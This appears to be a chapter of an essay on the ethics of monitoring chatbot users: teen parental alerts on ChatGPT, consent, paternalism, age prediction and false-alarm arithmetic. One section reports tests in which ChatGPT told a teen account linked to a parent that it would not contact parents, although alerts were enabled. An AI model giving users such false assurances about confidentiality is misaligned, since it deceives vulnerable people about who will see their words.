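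Making sure that users understand the monitoring is harder. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full report of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, drew on a review of more than 31 official policies to find out how OpenAI handles teenagers' data. OpenAI's documents lacked a clear disclosure or an expected commitment on over a third of the reviewers' criteria. A fifteen-year-old is unlikely to read that many policies. Users can also forget even a clear explanation, because a monitor may do nothing noticeable for months.

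Whether consent is voluntary depends largely on what the person would lose by refusing. Competence applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a man may be competent to turn on alerts when he is well but not competent to turn them off during a psychotic episode a month later. Protective monitoring is meant for the times when competence is most in doubt. The ability to withdraw also matters more here than in surgery, because monitoring can go on for years, and a girl who agreed to it at thirteen may see it differently at seventeen.

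### Assent, proxy consent and notice

Weaker forms of agreement can be mistaken for consent. A nineteen-year-old who turns on alerts to his mother consents to them. If a fourteen-year-old does the same, his agreement is usually only *assent*, which carries some weight, but he lacks the full authority to decide. His mother can give *proxy consent*, which is permission on behalf of someone who cannot yet give it. She has to decide in his interests, whereas an adult consenting for himself may do so for foolish reasons. Researchers who study children usually ask for both the parent's permission and the child's assent.

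Proxy consent fits monitoring badly in one respect, because the person consenting may have a personal stake in the decision. A mother who agrees to her son's appendix operation gets nothing for herself, but if she agrees to alerts, she authorises a company to send her information about him that she may want out of worry or curiosity. She may still judge his interests correctly.

*Notice* doesn't require agreement. A sign in a shop about security cameras lets customers adjust their behaviour or leave, which is better than secrecy, but a customer who walks past it hasn't authorised anything. Accepting terms of service looks more like consent because the user clicks a button. The click may bind her legally, but it is weak evidence of what she understood, and she usually has to accept the whole document or do without the service. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission,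 but Common Sense Media found that the company doesn't verify this at sign-up. A teenager can therefore accept the terms without a parent's permission and without understanding much of what he is agreeing to.

### Whether linking accounts is consent

Linking a teenager's ChatGPT account to a parent's requires more than a click to accept a long document, since the teenager can decline the invitation or end the link later. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, as saying that the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy with giving parents enough information to act on.

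Users are fairly well informed when they agree to the arrangement but less so afterwards, because OpenAI has changed what the alerts cover. A girl who accepted an invitation in January 2026 agreed to alerts about self-harm. According to Common Sense Media, the eating-disorder alerts went live on 10 September, and OpenAI didn't tell parents when features became available. Her January acceptance doesn't obviously cover a message to her father about what she eats. People can agree in advance to reasonable changes, but this one concerns a different part of her life and uses a looser standard of danger.

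Competence to consent varies with age, but Common Sense Media's testers found no detectable difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. A 13-year-old's acceptance of monitoring is only assent, so it also needs a parent's proxy consent. A 17-year-old can probably understand the arrangement about as well as an adult.

Whether the acceptance is voluntary depends on what happens at home. A father who says "link the accounts or you can't use ChatGPT" is applying pressure, but he may well be entitled to decide whether his thirteen-year-old uses a chatbot. If so, his condition gives her an option she didn't have before. A father who threatens to stop paying for his seventeen-year-old's therapy unless she accepts is taking away something he owes her, and her yes counts for very little as consent. OpenAI cannot see which of these conversations took place.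 Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside the company knows how many families have linked accounts, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how often teenagers refuse.

The hardest part of consenting to monitoring is withdrawing that consent, because OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager unlinks their account. A teenager who wants more privacy has to expect to be asked why they unlinked, and one who unlinks in order to write about self-harm may lead a parent to suspect that something is wrong.

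But it would wrong the parent not to tell him that his child has unlinked her account. He may have allowed ChatGPT only because of the alerts, and he would keep relying on them after they had stopped. Someone who ends an arrangement with another person normally tells them. Notifying the parent is therefore compatible with consent, provided that he doesn't punish the child for unlinking. If he will take away her phone, she can hardly use her right to unlink.

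A teenager could also escape monitoring without telling anyone, by opening another account. Common Sense Media's testers ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. But escaping by deceiving one's parents and the company is evasion, and being able to do it doesn't make the original acceptance any freer.

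Linking is closest to consent for an older teenager whose parents would have accepted a refusal. For a thirteen-year-old, it combines the child's assent with proxy consent from a parent, which may be all anyone can reasonably ask for at that age.

### School accounts

A pupil needs her school account to hand in her homework, so she cannot refuse to have the account scanned without giving up part of her schooling. If the school explains the scanning well, she has had good notice. If her parents sign a form, they may have given proxy consent, but not if the school would withhold the account from any family that declined.

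A pupil can keep private matters off her school account if she has another device, but that is difficult if her only computer is the school's laptop. Schools do many things without pupils' consent, such as taking attendance and setting examinations, and some of them are plainly justified. Scanning pupils' accounts may also be justified without consent, but the school has to show that it protects pupils and is proportionate to the danger, because it can't rely on an agreement they had no chance to refuse.

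### What chatbots tell users about confidentiality

Users can ask a chatbot who is watching, which they can't do with a camera or a bank statement. On 17 September 2026, Common Sense Media's testers used an account registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent's, with alerts turned on. ChatGPT described itself as nonjudgmental and stated that it would not contact parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, as telling the website Futurism that a teenager can discuss suicide or self-harm for up to an hour, hear from ChatGPT that it won't tell anybody, and set off no alert.

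The testers were playing teenage characters, and the published report doesn't say how often they received such assurances. OpenAI disputes the findings on alerts because much of that testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. But even if the link was still pending that evening, the assurance would have become false by the next morning. ChatGPT's statement may also have been accurate in a narrow sense, since other software flags the conversation and OpenAI, rather than the chatbot, contacts the parent, but a worried sixteen-year-old is unlikely to make that distinction.

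Suppose a girl asks whether her father will be told what she writes, reads that he won't, and then writes that she has been cutting herself. She thinks she is confiding in private, but the system will alert her father if reviewers think the matter is serious enough. If they don't, her father won't be alerted, but only because of a judgement she knew nothing about, and a stranger may still have read her message. Whether her consent was valid depends on what she knew when she gave it. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon lies about the risks of an operation hasn't validly consented, even if the operation goes well.

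Consent to monitoring continues from day to day, and each time she writes she can choose what to include. A false answer at midnight takes that choice away when she is trying to use it. OpenAI might reply that she learned about alerts when she accepted the link, but the false answer comes later and addresses her exact question, so she has good reason to believe it.

The stakes are even higher for some users. One tester, posing as a teenager in crisis, wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A real girl in that position needs to know whether it might do so, so that she can leave things out or call a helpline instead.

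The best argument for the false assurance is that it encourages disclosure. Many people with suicidal thoughts understate them when they expect disclosure to lead to a phone call, so an honest answer will prevent some disclosures, one of which could have saved a life. But the assurance works only until the first alert, after which the girl will know it was false, and her friends probably will too. Counsellors face the same problem and generally handle it by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the outset.

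Parents and teenagers may also be relying on contradictory promises. Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will hear that the chatbot tells them if their child is in trouble. If the child hears that it won't, at least one of them has consented based on a false belief.

OpenAI's alert system for adults handles this better. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify her chosen contact and suggests ways she could start the conversation with that person herself. Reviewers decide whether to send the alert only after this.

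### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

Trusted Contact is a mild kind of advance agreement. The chosen person has a week to accept. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis, so it helps to choose a contact while well. But the user can remove the contact at any time, so someone who no longer wants help can cancel the agreement, possibly during the crisis it was meant for.

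A *Ulysses contract* is designed to prevent that. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. The psychiatric version is called a self-binding directive. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might instruct her doctors to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she objects at the time. She could also record her wishes in an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, which she can write alone. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a self-binding directive needs the signature of someone from the treatment team, can authorise compulsory admission, and cannot be revoked in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges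 of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

The argument for these directives starts from autonomy. The woman has been through several episodes and knows that she stops sleeping, feels marvellous, refuses treatment and spends her savings. A doctor who lets her refuse this time puts her wishes during the episode ahead of what she has wanted for most of her adult life. On this view, the directive gives her more control over her own future, and refusing to honour it would be paternalistic.

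*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people with the condition. Of these, 77 per cent said it was a good idea for an advance care plan to hold even if they no longer agreed with it when ill, and 10 per cent said it was not. Among the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89 per cent mentioned that illness distorts their thinking. Having been detained didn't seem to put people off. Of the 193 respondents who had been detained at least once, 165 (85 per cent) supported the idea, compared with 82 per cent of all those who gave reasons.

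The survey probably overstates support. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The minority who were opposed also raised a serious objection. Of the 65 who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues surveyed 1,011 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities. Between 4 and 13 per cent had completed an advance directive, depending on the city, though at least two-thirds in each said they would want one if somebody helped them. There is some evidence that ordinary advance directives work. In 2016, Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled four randomised trials of advance statements and found 23 per cent fewer compulsory admissions among patients who had the chance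 to make one. Those trials didn't test agreements that override a patient's later wishes, so the benefit may come from planning with a doctor rather than from being overruled.

The main objection is that people may still be competent when they change their minds. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) consider patients who ask in advance for compulsory care because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. These patients can usually understand and weigh a decision even in a crisis, so detaining them after they change their minds overrides a competent refusal, even though they once asked to be detained. Lundahl and colleagues add that hospital care has uncertain benefits for this group and may leave patients less able to cope alone. They would accept compulsion only if the patient lacks competence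 at the time and the care is likely to help, and the justification then depends little on the contract.

The objection is powerful against locking someone up or medicating them by force. It has less force against a phone call.

### The gambler who says stop

The man who asked his sister to watch his bank account falls between the two medical cases. As Lundahl and colleagues note, people with addictions are generally legally competent, unlike someone in a severe manic state. So when he rings at two in the morning and tells her to stop watching, she can't assume he has lost the ability to decide.

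Suppose a man agrees on Sunday to let his sister monitor him, then later asks her to stop. If he didn't say on Sunday what she should do if he changed his mind, she should stop. People can withdraw consent unless they have clearly arranged otherwise, and if she continued, she would be acting on an arrangement he never made.

Suppose instead that he told her, "If I ask you to stop late at night, give it two days." He predicted this demand, so she has good grounds to keep watching until Wednesday. The intrusion is small, since the monitoring covers only payments to betting firms and he can end it by waiting. People already accept much longer commitments of this kind. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed betting websites for a minimum of six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel early. But GAMSTOP only blocks his access to the websites, while his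 sister learns something about him each time he lapses, which is a reason to keep the delay short.

Three months later, on an ordinary afternoon, he says he has joined a support group and wants his bank account to himself again. The Sunday agreement doesn't cover this. His sister may be right to worry that he is making a mistake. But if she answers that the addiction is making him ask, and would say the same whenever he asked, then no refusal of his could count. From then on, her monitoring is based on her own view of what is good for him, and she needs a justification that doesn't depend on his earlier agreement.

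## Paternalism towards children and adults

If the gambler's sister keeps watching his account after he withdraws his agreement, this is paternalism, because she is acting for his good without his consent. In ordinary speech the word is usually an accusation, but philosophers mostly use it to describe a kind of act, and then ask when such acts are justified.

### Dworkin's definition

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if three conditions hold:

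1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will make the other better off, or otherwise promote the other's interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define. Lying to someone or threatening to restrain them clearly meets it. He is less sure that a wife meets it by hiding her sleeping pills from a husband she fears may be suicidal.

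It is similarly unclear whether monitoring without intervening is paternalistic. Suppose a school scans a pupil's essays but never acts on what it finds. If she knows about the scanning and leaves things out, the school has affected how she uses her autonomy. *Internal and External Paternalism* more readily counts such cases as paternalism, because its definition covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. Secret scanning changes none of her decisions, so it interferes with her autonomy only if autonomy includes a right to decide who reads her words.

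The second condition covers people who don't know what someone is doing to them, so hidden monitoring still meets it. But an adult who sets up a Trusted Contact has consented, so alerts to that contact aren't paternalistic unless she has changed her mind.

The word "only" in the third condition is a problem because, read literally, it means that a company with an additional, selfish motive is not acting paternalistically. OpenAI, for example, presumably looks for signs of self-harm partly to avoid lawsuits and to comply with state laws. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong. For judging monitors, it makes more sense to look at the reason the company gives its users. If it tells them that it reads their messages for their own safety, it should be able to defend doing so on that ground.

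### Harm to oneself and harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others, which is known as the *harm principle*. In his view, a person's own good, whether physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, though it is good grounds for reasoning or pleading with him.

A chatbot that urges a suicidal adult to call a crisis line stays within Mill's limits, because she can ignore it. An alert to her husband is harder to classify. The alert doesn't force anyone to do anything, but the company sends it so that he will act, and he may take her to hospital against her will.

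The harm principle allows interference with someone who threatens a classmate, and stopping them isn't paternalism. A school that scans for both threats and suicidal thoughts therefore needs a separate justification for each. It can't defend reading one pupil's poems for signs of despair by pointing to a threat it found in another pupil's email.

Defenders of monitoring sometimes argue that the harm principle permits interference to prevent suicide, since suicide devastates families. The grief is real, but if causing grief were enough to justify interference, the principle would protect very little. People also cause their families grief by emigrating, leaving a marriage or giving up a religion.

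### The unsafe bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks people should warn him and leave the decision to him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

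*Soft paternalism* builds on this example. In Joel Feinberg's version, others may stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is substantially involuntary, or if they need to hold him back briefly to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, alcohol and mental disturbance can all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg also thought that more dangerous and irreversible choices had to be more fully voluntary, so a drunk man might be fit to order a pizza but not to sell his house.

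Once the man on the bridge shows that he understands the danger, a soft paternalist has to let him proceed, even if he wants to die, whereas a *hard paternalist* may still stop him.

### The case for intervening in a suicidal crisis

The soft paternalist argument for acting on a suicidal user's messages is that an acute crisis impairs her choice and will often pass, while death is irreversible. Other people may therefore hold her back temporarily, as long as they leave the decision to her once she can think clearly.

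The first premise has some support. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* describes a proposed clinical state, the suicide crisis syndrome, in which thinking becomes rigid and hopelessness frantic, perhaps only minutes or hours before an attempt. Someone in that state may be unable to see any alternative. But not every attempt happens this way. *The forever decision* (2024), which draws on interviews with people who survived an attempt, stresses planning and preparation. A person can plan carefully while severely depressed, so planning doesn't prove that her judgement is sound. However, inferring that it is unsound merely from her wish to die would be circular, because no suicidal person could then be found to have sound judgement. The premise is least convincing for someone with a terminal illness whose wish to die has stayed the same for months.

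The second premise has better evidence. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Over 42 days, they answered 20,255 short surveys on their phones, some only ten minutes apart. States of elevated suicidal thinking lasted between one and three hours on average. A person's intent at one moment helped to predict their intent for the next two or three hours, while their *desire* to die remained predictive for about 20 hours. Surveys hours apart gave an estimate of 9.5 hours for how long severe desire lasted, but the more frequent surveys reduced it to 1.4 hours.

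People who survive suicide attempts also tend to describe a short crisis. *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009) reports interviews with 82 patients within three days of an attempt. Nearly half said ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes in India. In a study of people who had nearly died, summarised in Means Matter's *When?*, 71 per cent said they acted within an hour of deciding.

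All these people survived, though, and those who die may have deliberated longer. In the 2009 interviews, the patients who deliberated longer had been more intent on dying.

Suicidal thoughts also come back. The median participant in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues had experienced them on 1,825 days, the equivalent of five years. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults* reports that two-thirds of young Germans who had suicidal thoughts had them for more than a year, and three-quarters had more than one episode. But *Understanding the onset and remission of suicidal thoughts in Australian men* followed 1,049 men with a history of such thoughts, and about two-thirds did not report them again over roughly nine years.

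The intention to act often passes within hours, while the trouble behind it can last for years. This is a strong reason to keep someone safe that night, but a much weaker reason to read their messages for years afterwards.

Nobody disputes the third premise, but it doesn't justify intervention by itself. Competent adults may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, even though death is irreversible. Irreversibility does justify delay, because a woman whom others wrongly stop tonight can still make her own decision later, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of wrongly leaving her alone. But some interventions also do lasting damage, such as an alert that reveals to a violent father that his daughter is gay.

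### From a brief check to constant watching

The passer-by stops a man who is already at the bridge and lets go after finding out what he knows, but a monitor has to read everybody's messages to find out who is at risk. By OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the company has to check about 666 other people each week for each one who does. In Dworkin's earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, paternalism is *impure* when it interferes with more people than it protects. Universal monitoring looks impure in any given week, although any of those 666 people might need its protection some day.

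The evidence that crises are short makes this difficulty worse. It is the best reason for a brief intervention, but it is also a reason for permanent surveillance, because if many people act within minutes, monitoring has to start before the crisis does. Even then the surveillance may not work, since an alert that waits for a human reviewer can easily take more than ten minutes. *The duration of the suicidal process* concludes that professionals have limited scope to help in this phase. Because 77 per cent of the patients had some contact with another person during it, the study recommends teaching the general public to recognise the signs.

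Watching everyone all the time isn't always objectionable. A lifeguard watches every swimmer, though nearly all of them need no help. But the swimmers can see the lifeguard, who learns little about them beyond how well they swim and stops watching when they go home. Software that scans a pupil's email at the weekend collects far more information about her, and does so while she is at home.

Mill discussed a comparable problem in the sale of poisons, which some people buy for murder and many more for useful purposes. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would burden innocent buyers too much. But he was willing to have sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. So even Mill accepted a check on every buyer, but only at the sale of one dangerous product and to prevent crimes against others. He also warned that governments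 abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some offence easier to commit.

The permission for brief checks therefore covers some monitoring of users. A scan that users know about, that looks only for signs of serious danger and keeps nothing else, is fairly close to the lifeguard or the poison register. A system that records each user's moods in case one turns out to matter is different, because it treats every adult's judgement as doubtful all the time, whereas soft paternalism presumes that adults are competent until there is some sign otherwise.

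Even the narrow scan needs a further argument, because a reason to stop one person doesn't justify reading everyone's conversations. Dworkin describes an argument that might work. We all know that we could become depressed, so we might all agree in advance to short interventions that would prevent suicide while others found out whether we were ill. (This agreement is imagined, unlike the actual ones that patients make with their doctors.) People might accept a light scan as a similar kind of insurance. But sensible people would want to know its drawbacks and how often it helps, and nobody yet knows how many deaths these alerts prevent.

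### Overruling voluntary choices

Hard paternalists don't need to find out whether a choice is voluntary. The American philosopher Sarah Conly defends their position in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people reason badly in predictable ways and so often defeat their own long-term aims. For example, they are too optimistic about their own risks and care too little about the future. Conly sees little point in respecting such mistakes. She would let the law overrule a choice that conflicts with the person's long-term aims, provided that the law works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient means available. She thinks a ban on cigarettes would meet these conditions.

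Monitoring would struggle to meet her conditions, since nobody has shown that it works and it burdens everyone whose messages are scanned, whereas a cigarette ban doesn't require anybody to read smokers' letters. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) lists a more general worry among the liberal arguments, which is that a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm in the long run than strictly refusing it, even if it does good in some cases.

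Hard paternalists can draw a different argument, based on liberty itself, from Mill's treatment of slavery. Mill held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. Suicide also ends all future choices, so one might conclude that respect for autonomy requires us to prevent it. But suicide differs from slavery in that it doesn't leave the person living under someone else's will, which is the condition that liberty is supposed to prevent.

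In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as trying to benefit someone because you think they can't be relied on to manage some part of their life well. This definition doesn't require interference, so a company that only monitors its users can still be acting paternalistically. Quong thinks paternalism between adults is normally wrong because the judgement behind it denies the other person's standing as an equal who can run their own life. In *Paternalism* (1999), Suber similarly notes that paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they protect.

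But such a judgement can be both true and limited. A woman who takes her friend's car keys after his fifth drink judges only that he can't drive safely tonight, and by morning he will probably agree. A friend who sits up with someone in a suicidal crisis makes a similarly limited judgement. This reply works less well for a monitor, which starts reading before it has any evidence about the person. Its defenders can say that scanning everyone singles nobody out, which may well reduce resentment. But Quong's complaint is about how people should regard one another, and a company could regard all its adult customers as incapable without offending any of them.

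### Authority over children as they grow

Small children can't manage most of their lives, so treating them as unable to doesn't insult them. According to Dworkin, Mill put the burden of proof on the person who objects to paternalism when it concerns a child, and on the paternalist when it concerns a competent adult. Authority that rests on a child's immaturity fades gradually, and sooner for some decisions than for others, so it would be strange if the burden moved overnight on an eighteenth birthday. A fourteen-year-old may be able to choose her friends but unable to recognise an adult who is grooming her.

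Parents also have to give up some control before the child is fully competent, because she becomes competent partly by making decisions. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope calls this the argument from the developmental value of choice. A parent who waits for proof of good judgement before allowing any choices may never get that proof.

A suicidal crisis can impair an adult's choices as well as a child's, so age matters less to the case for intervening in one than it does in situations short of a crisis. A father may reasonably want to know that his thirteen-year-old is skipping meals, but he has a much weaker claim to know this about a seventeen-year-old. ChatGPT's rules hardly reflect this difference. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a single set of principles for everyone from 13 to 17, and users are treated as adults once they turn 18.

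### Age prediction

A company that applies different rules to adults and teenagers has to know which users are which, and many teenagers give a false date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) announced software that estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. The software uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave.

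When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to the teenage settings, which restrict content including graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult given these settings can keep them and use ChatGPT without advertisements, or prove their age to an outside firm called Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI then stops running its own age predictions on the account.

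TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been put in the teenage version. Some were angrier about having to prove their age with a selfie than about the mistake, and one threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. A selfie may also fail to correct the mistake. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) cites American government tests in which even the best software for estimating age from a face was wrong by an average of three to five years for teenagers. A nineteen-year-old who looks young could therefore fail the check and have to produce an identity document.

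Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system also classified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. In the tests where adult-registered accounts never switched to the teenage version, the chatbot still seemed to accept what the testers told it about their age. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the chatbot even remarked on how much people vary "at 13".

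OpenAI's default implies that treating a teenager as an adult is worse than treating an adult as a teenager. Suppose it is nine times as bad. The company should apply the teenage settings whenever it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that the user is under 18, and of every hundred accounts at that threshold, ninety would belong to adults. The ratio is defensible if the adult loses only some violent role play and can get it back in two minutes. It is harder to defend for a novelist whose book deals with self-harm, or for someone who has no identity document and whose selfie fails the age check. A teenager mistaken for an adult loses only as much protection as the settings actually provide, and the tests of ChatGPT for Teens suggest that this is less than parents assume.

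The age prediction is also a form of monitoring, and it covers every adult who hasn't verified their age. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well such methods work and rated the assurance they give as low. In an Australian survey that they cite, only about 16 per cent of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks what people do online to guess their age. Proving one's age to Persona is more like the stop at Mill's bridge, since it happens once and OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age. Privacy-minded adults might prefer it for that reason, but OpenAI doesn't offer it to every account, so some may be unable to end the predictions before the software gets their age wrong.

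## False alarms and missed emergencies

Software that tries to detect users in danger of killing themselves will raise many false alarms even if it is accurate, because very few users are in that danger in any given week. Estimating users' ages is also hard, but teenagers are much less rare among users.

### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

The software's *precision* is the share of its alerts that concern a real danger. It depends on the *base rate*, the share of monitored people who are in danger in a given period. It also depends on the software's *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone.

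As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 2,000 of them (0.2 per cent) are in danger this week. Software with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 1,800 of them and misses 200. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also flags 1 per cent of the other 998,000 users, which is 9,980 people. Only 1,800 of the 11,780 alerts concern someone in danger, a precision of 15 per cent. The odds are more than five to one that any given alert is false, but a father who has heard that the software is 99 per cent accurate will probably assume that the alert he receives is almost certainly right.

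In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity,

precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*)]

The same software is far more precise where danger is common. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients are in danger, its precision would be 91 per cent. A company that tests its software on psychiatric patients, or on a set of messages selected so that half are alarming, can therefore report a high precision that won't hold for ordinary users.

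The base rate also depends on what counts as danger. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, note that about 20 per cent of American high school students say they have seriously considered suicide, and 9 per cent say they have attempted it. Two schools might both say that their software detects "suicide risk" when one wants to find every pupil who has had such thoughts and the other wants to find pupils who will make an attempt this week. Such thoughts are common enough that most of the first school's alerts could be right, but an attempt in any given week is very rare.

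False alarms also accumulate. If a random 1 per cent of safe users set off a false alarm each week, about 41 per cent will have set off at least one within a year. In practice, fewer people would probably set off false alarms, but some would do so repeatedly, such as a novelist with a suicidal narrator or a student nurse revising for an exam on overdoses.

### What human review can fix

Reviewers can remove many false alarms before anyone else hears of them. Suppose they pass on 95 per cent of the true alerts in the example and discard 90 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 1,710 true alerts and 998 false ones, and precision rises from 15 to 63 per cent. To reach the same precision without reviewers, the software would need to cut its false alarms by about 90 per cent.

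But the reviewers also discard 90 true alerts, so the system now misses 290 people in danger instead of 200. And the reviewers have to read something written by each of the 9,980 users who were never in danger.

Many school monitoring systems may lack human review. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, and only six said they had people review the flags. The true number with human review may be higher, because the paper lists Gaggle among the companies without it, but the Associated Press article *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) confirms that Gaggle has it.

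Another way to filter out false alarms is to ask the pupil. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that tells a pupil it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. If she says yes, it asks what is happening and notifies the school. If she says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This gives her a chance to explain a joke before the school hears about it, but a pupil who is in danger and denies it may wait a day before anyone notices.

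### When an alert is worth sending

A precision of 15 per cent can be acceptable. People put up with smoke alarms that are mostly set off by cooking, because a false alarm is a minor nuisance and a real fire could kill them. The threshold for alerts can be set in the same way, by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed emergency.

Let *p* be the probability that a user is in danger, *B* the benefit of an alert when she is, and *C* the cost of an alert when she isn't. An alert does more good than harm on average if

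*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a true alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, then *B* is 20, *C* is 1 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. OpenAI in effect chooses a low threshold when it prefers a needless alert to silence.

This formula assumes that a true alert costs nothing. But a girl whose father learns from an alert that she has been cutting herself may resent how he found out, even if she needed his help. Let *D* be the trust lost with every alert, true or false. The condition becomes

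*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *D*

and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *D*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If *D* is 3, the threshold rises from 5 per cent to 4 ÷ 21, or 19 per cent. If *D* were as large as *B*, no alert would be worth sending, even if the danger were certain.

A survey by Burke and colleagues provides some evidence about the size of *D*. It covered 217 American parents who had recently received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's texts, searches and social media. About a quarter said the alert had damaged their child's trust in them. Yet 62 per cent said it had improved the relationship overall, and 32 per cent said the alert was how they first learned that their child might be at risk. For some families, then, *D* may be zero or even a gain.

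The survey probably makes the alerts look better than they are. MMGuardian deliberately makes its software highly sensitive, so it can flag slang or a message about somebody else. The researchers excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, which removed many of the false alarms. The parents had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each since subscribing. The researchers also didn't ask the children, who know better than their parents how much they trust them.

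The other two values are no easier to set. *B* is the average benefit of alerting someone about a user in danger, and most such alerts won't save a life. Many users in danger would survive anyway, some would have found help without the alert, and some parents will respond badly. A defender of monitoring therefore can't set *B* at the full value of a life and conclude that almost any suspicion justifies an alert. *C* depends on who receives the alert. A text message to a calm mother might lead to an awkward conversation with her son, but a visit from the police could frighten him for years. If that made *C* equal to 10, the threshold would be 33 per cent even before counting any lost trust. Calling the police should therefore require much stronger evidence than texting a parent.

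### Choosing how sensitive to be

Designers can usually make a monitor flag more or fewer people. Suppose the software in the example has a strict setting, with 60 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity, and a broad one, with 97 and 95 per cent. Without human review, the three settings would give these results:

| Setting | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | False alarms | Precision |
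|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,200 | 800 | 998 | 55% |
| Middle | 1,800 | 200 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Broad | 1,940 | 60 | 49,900 | 4% |

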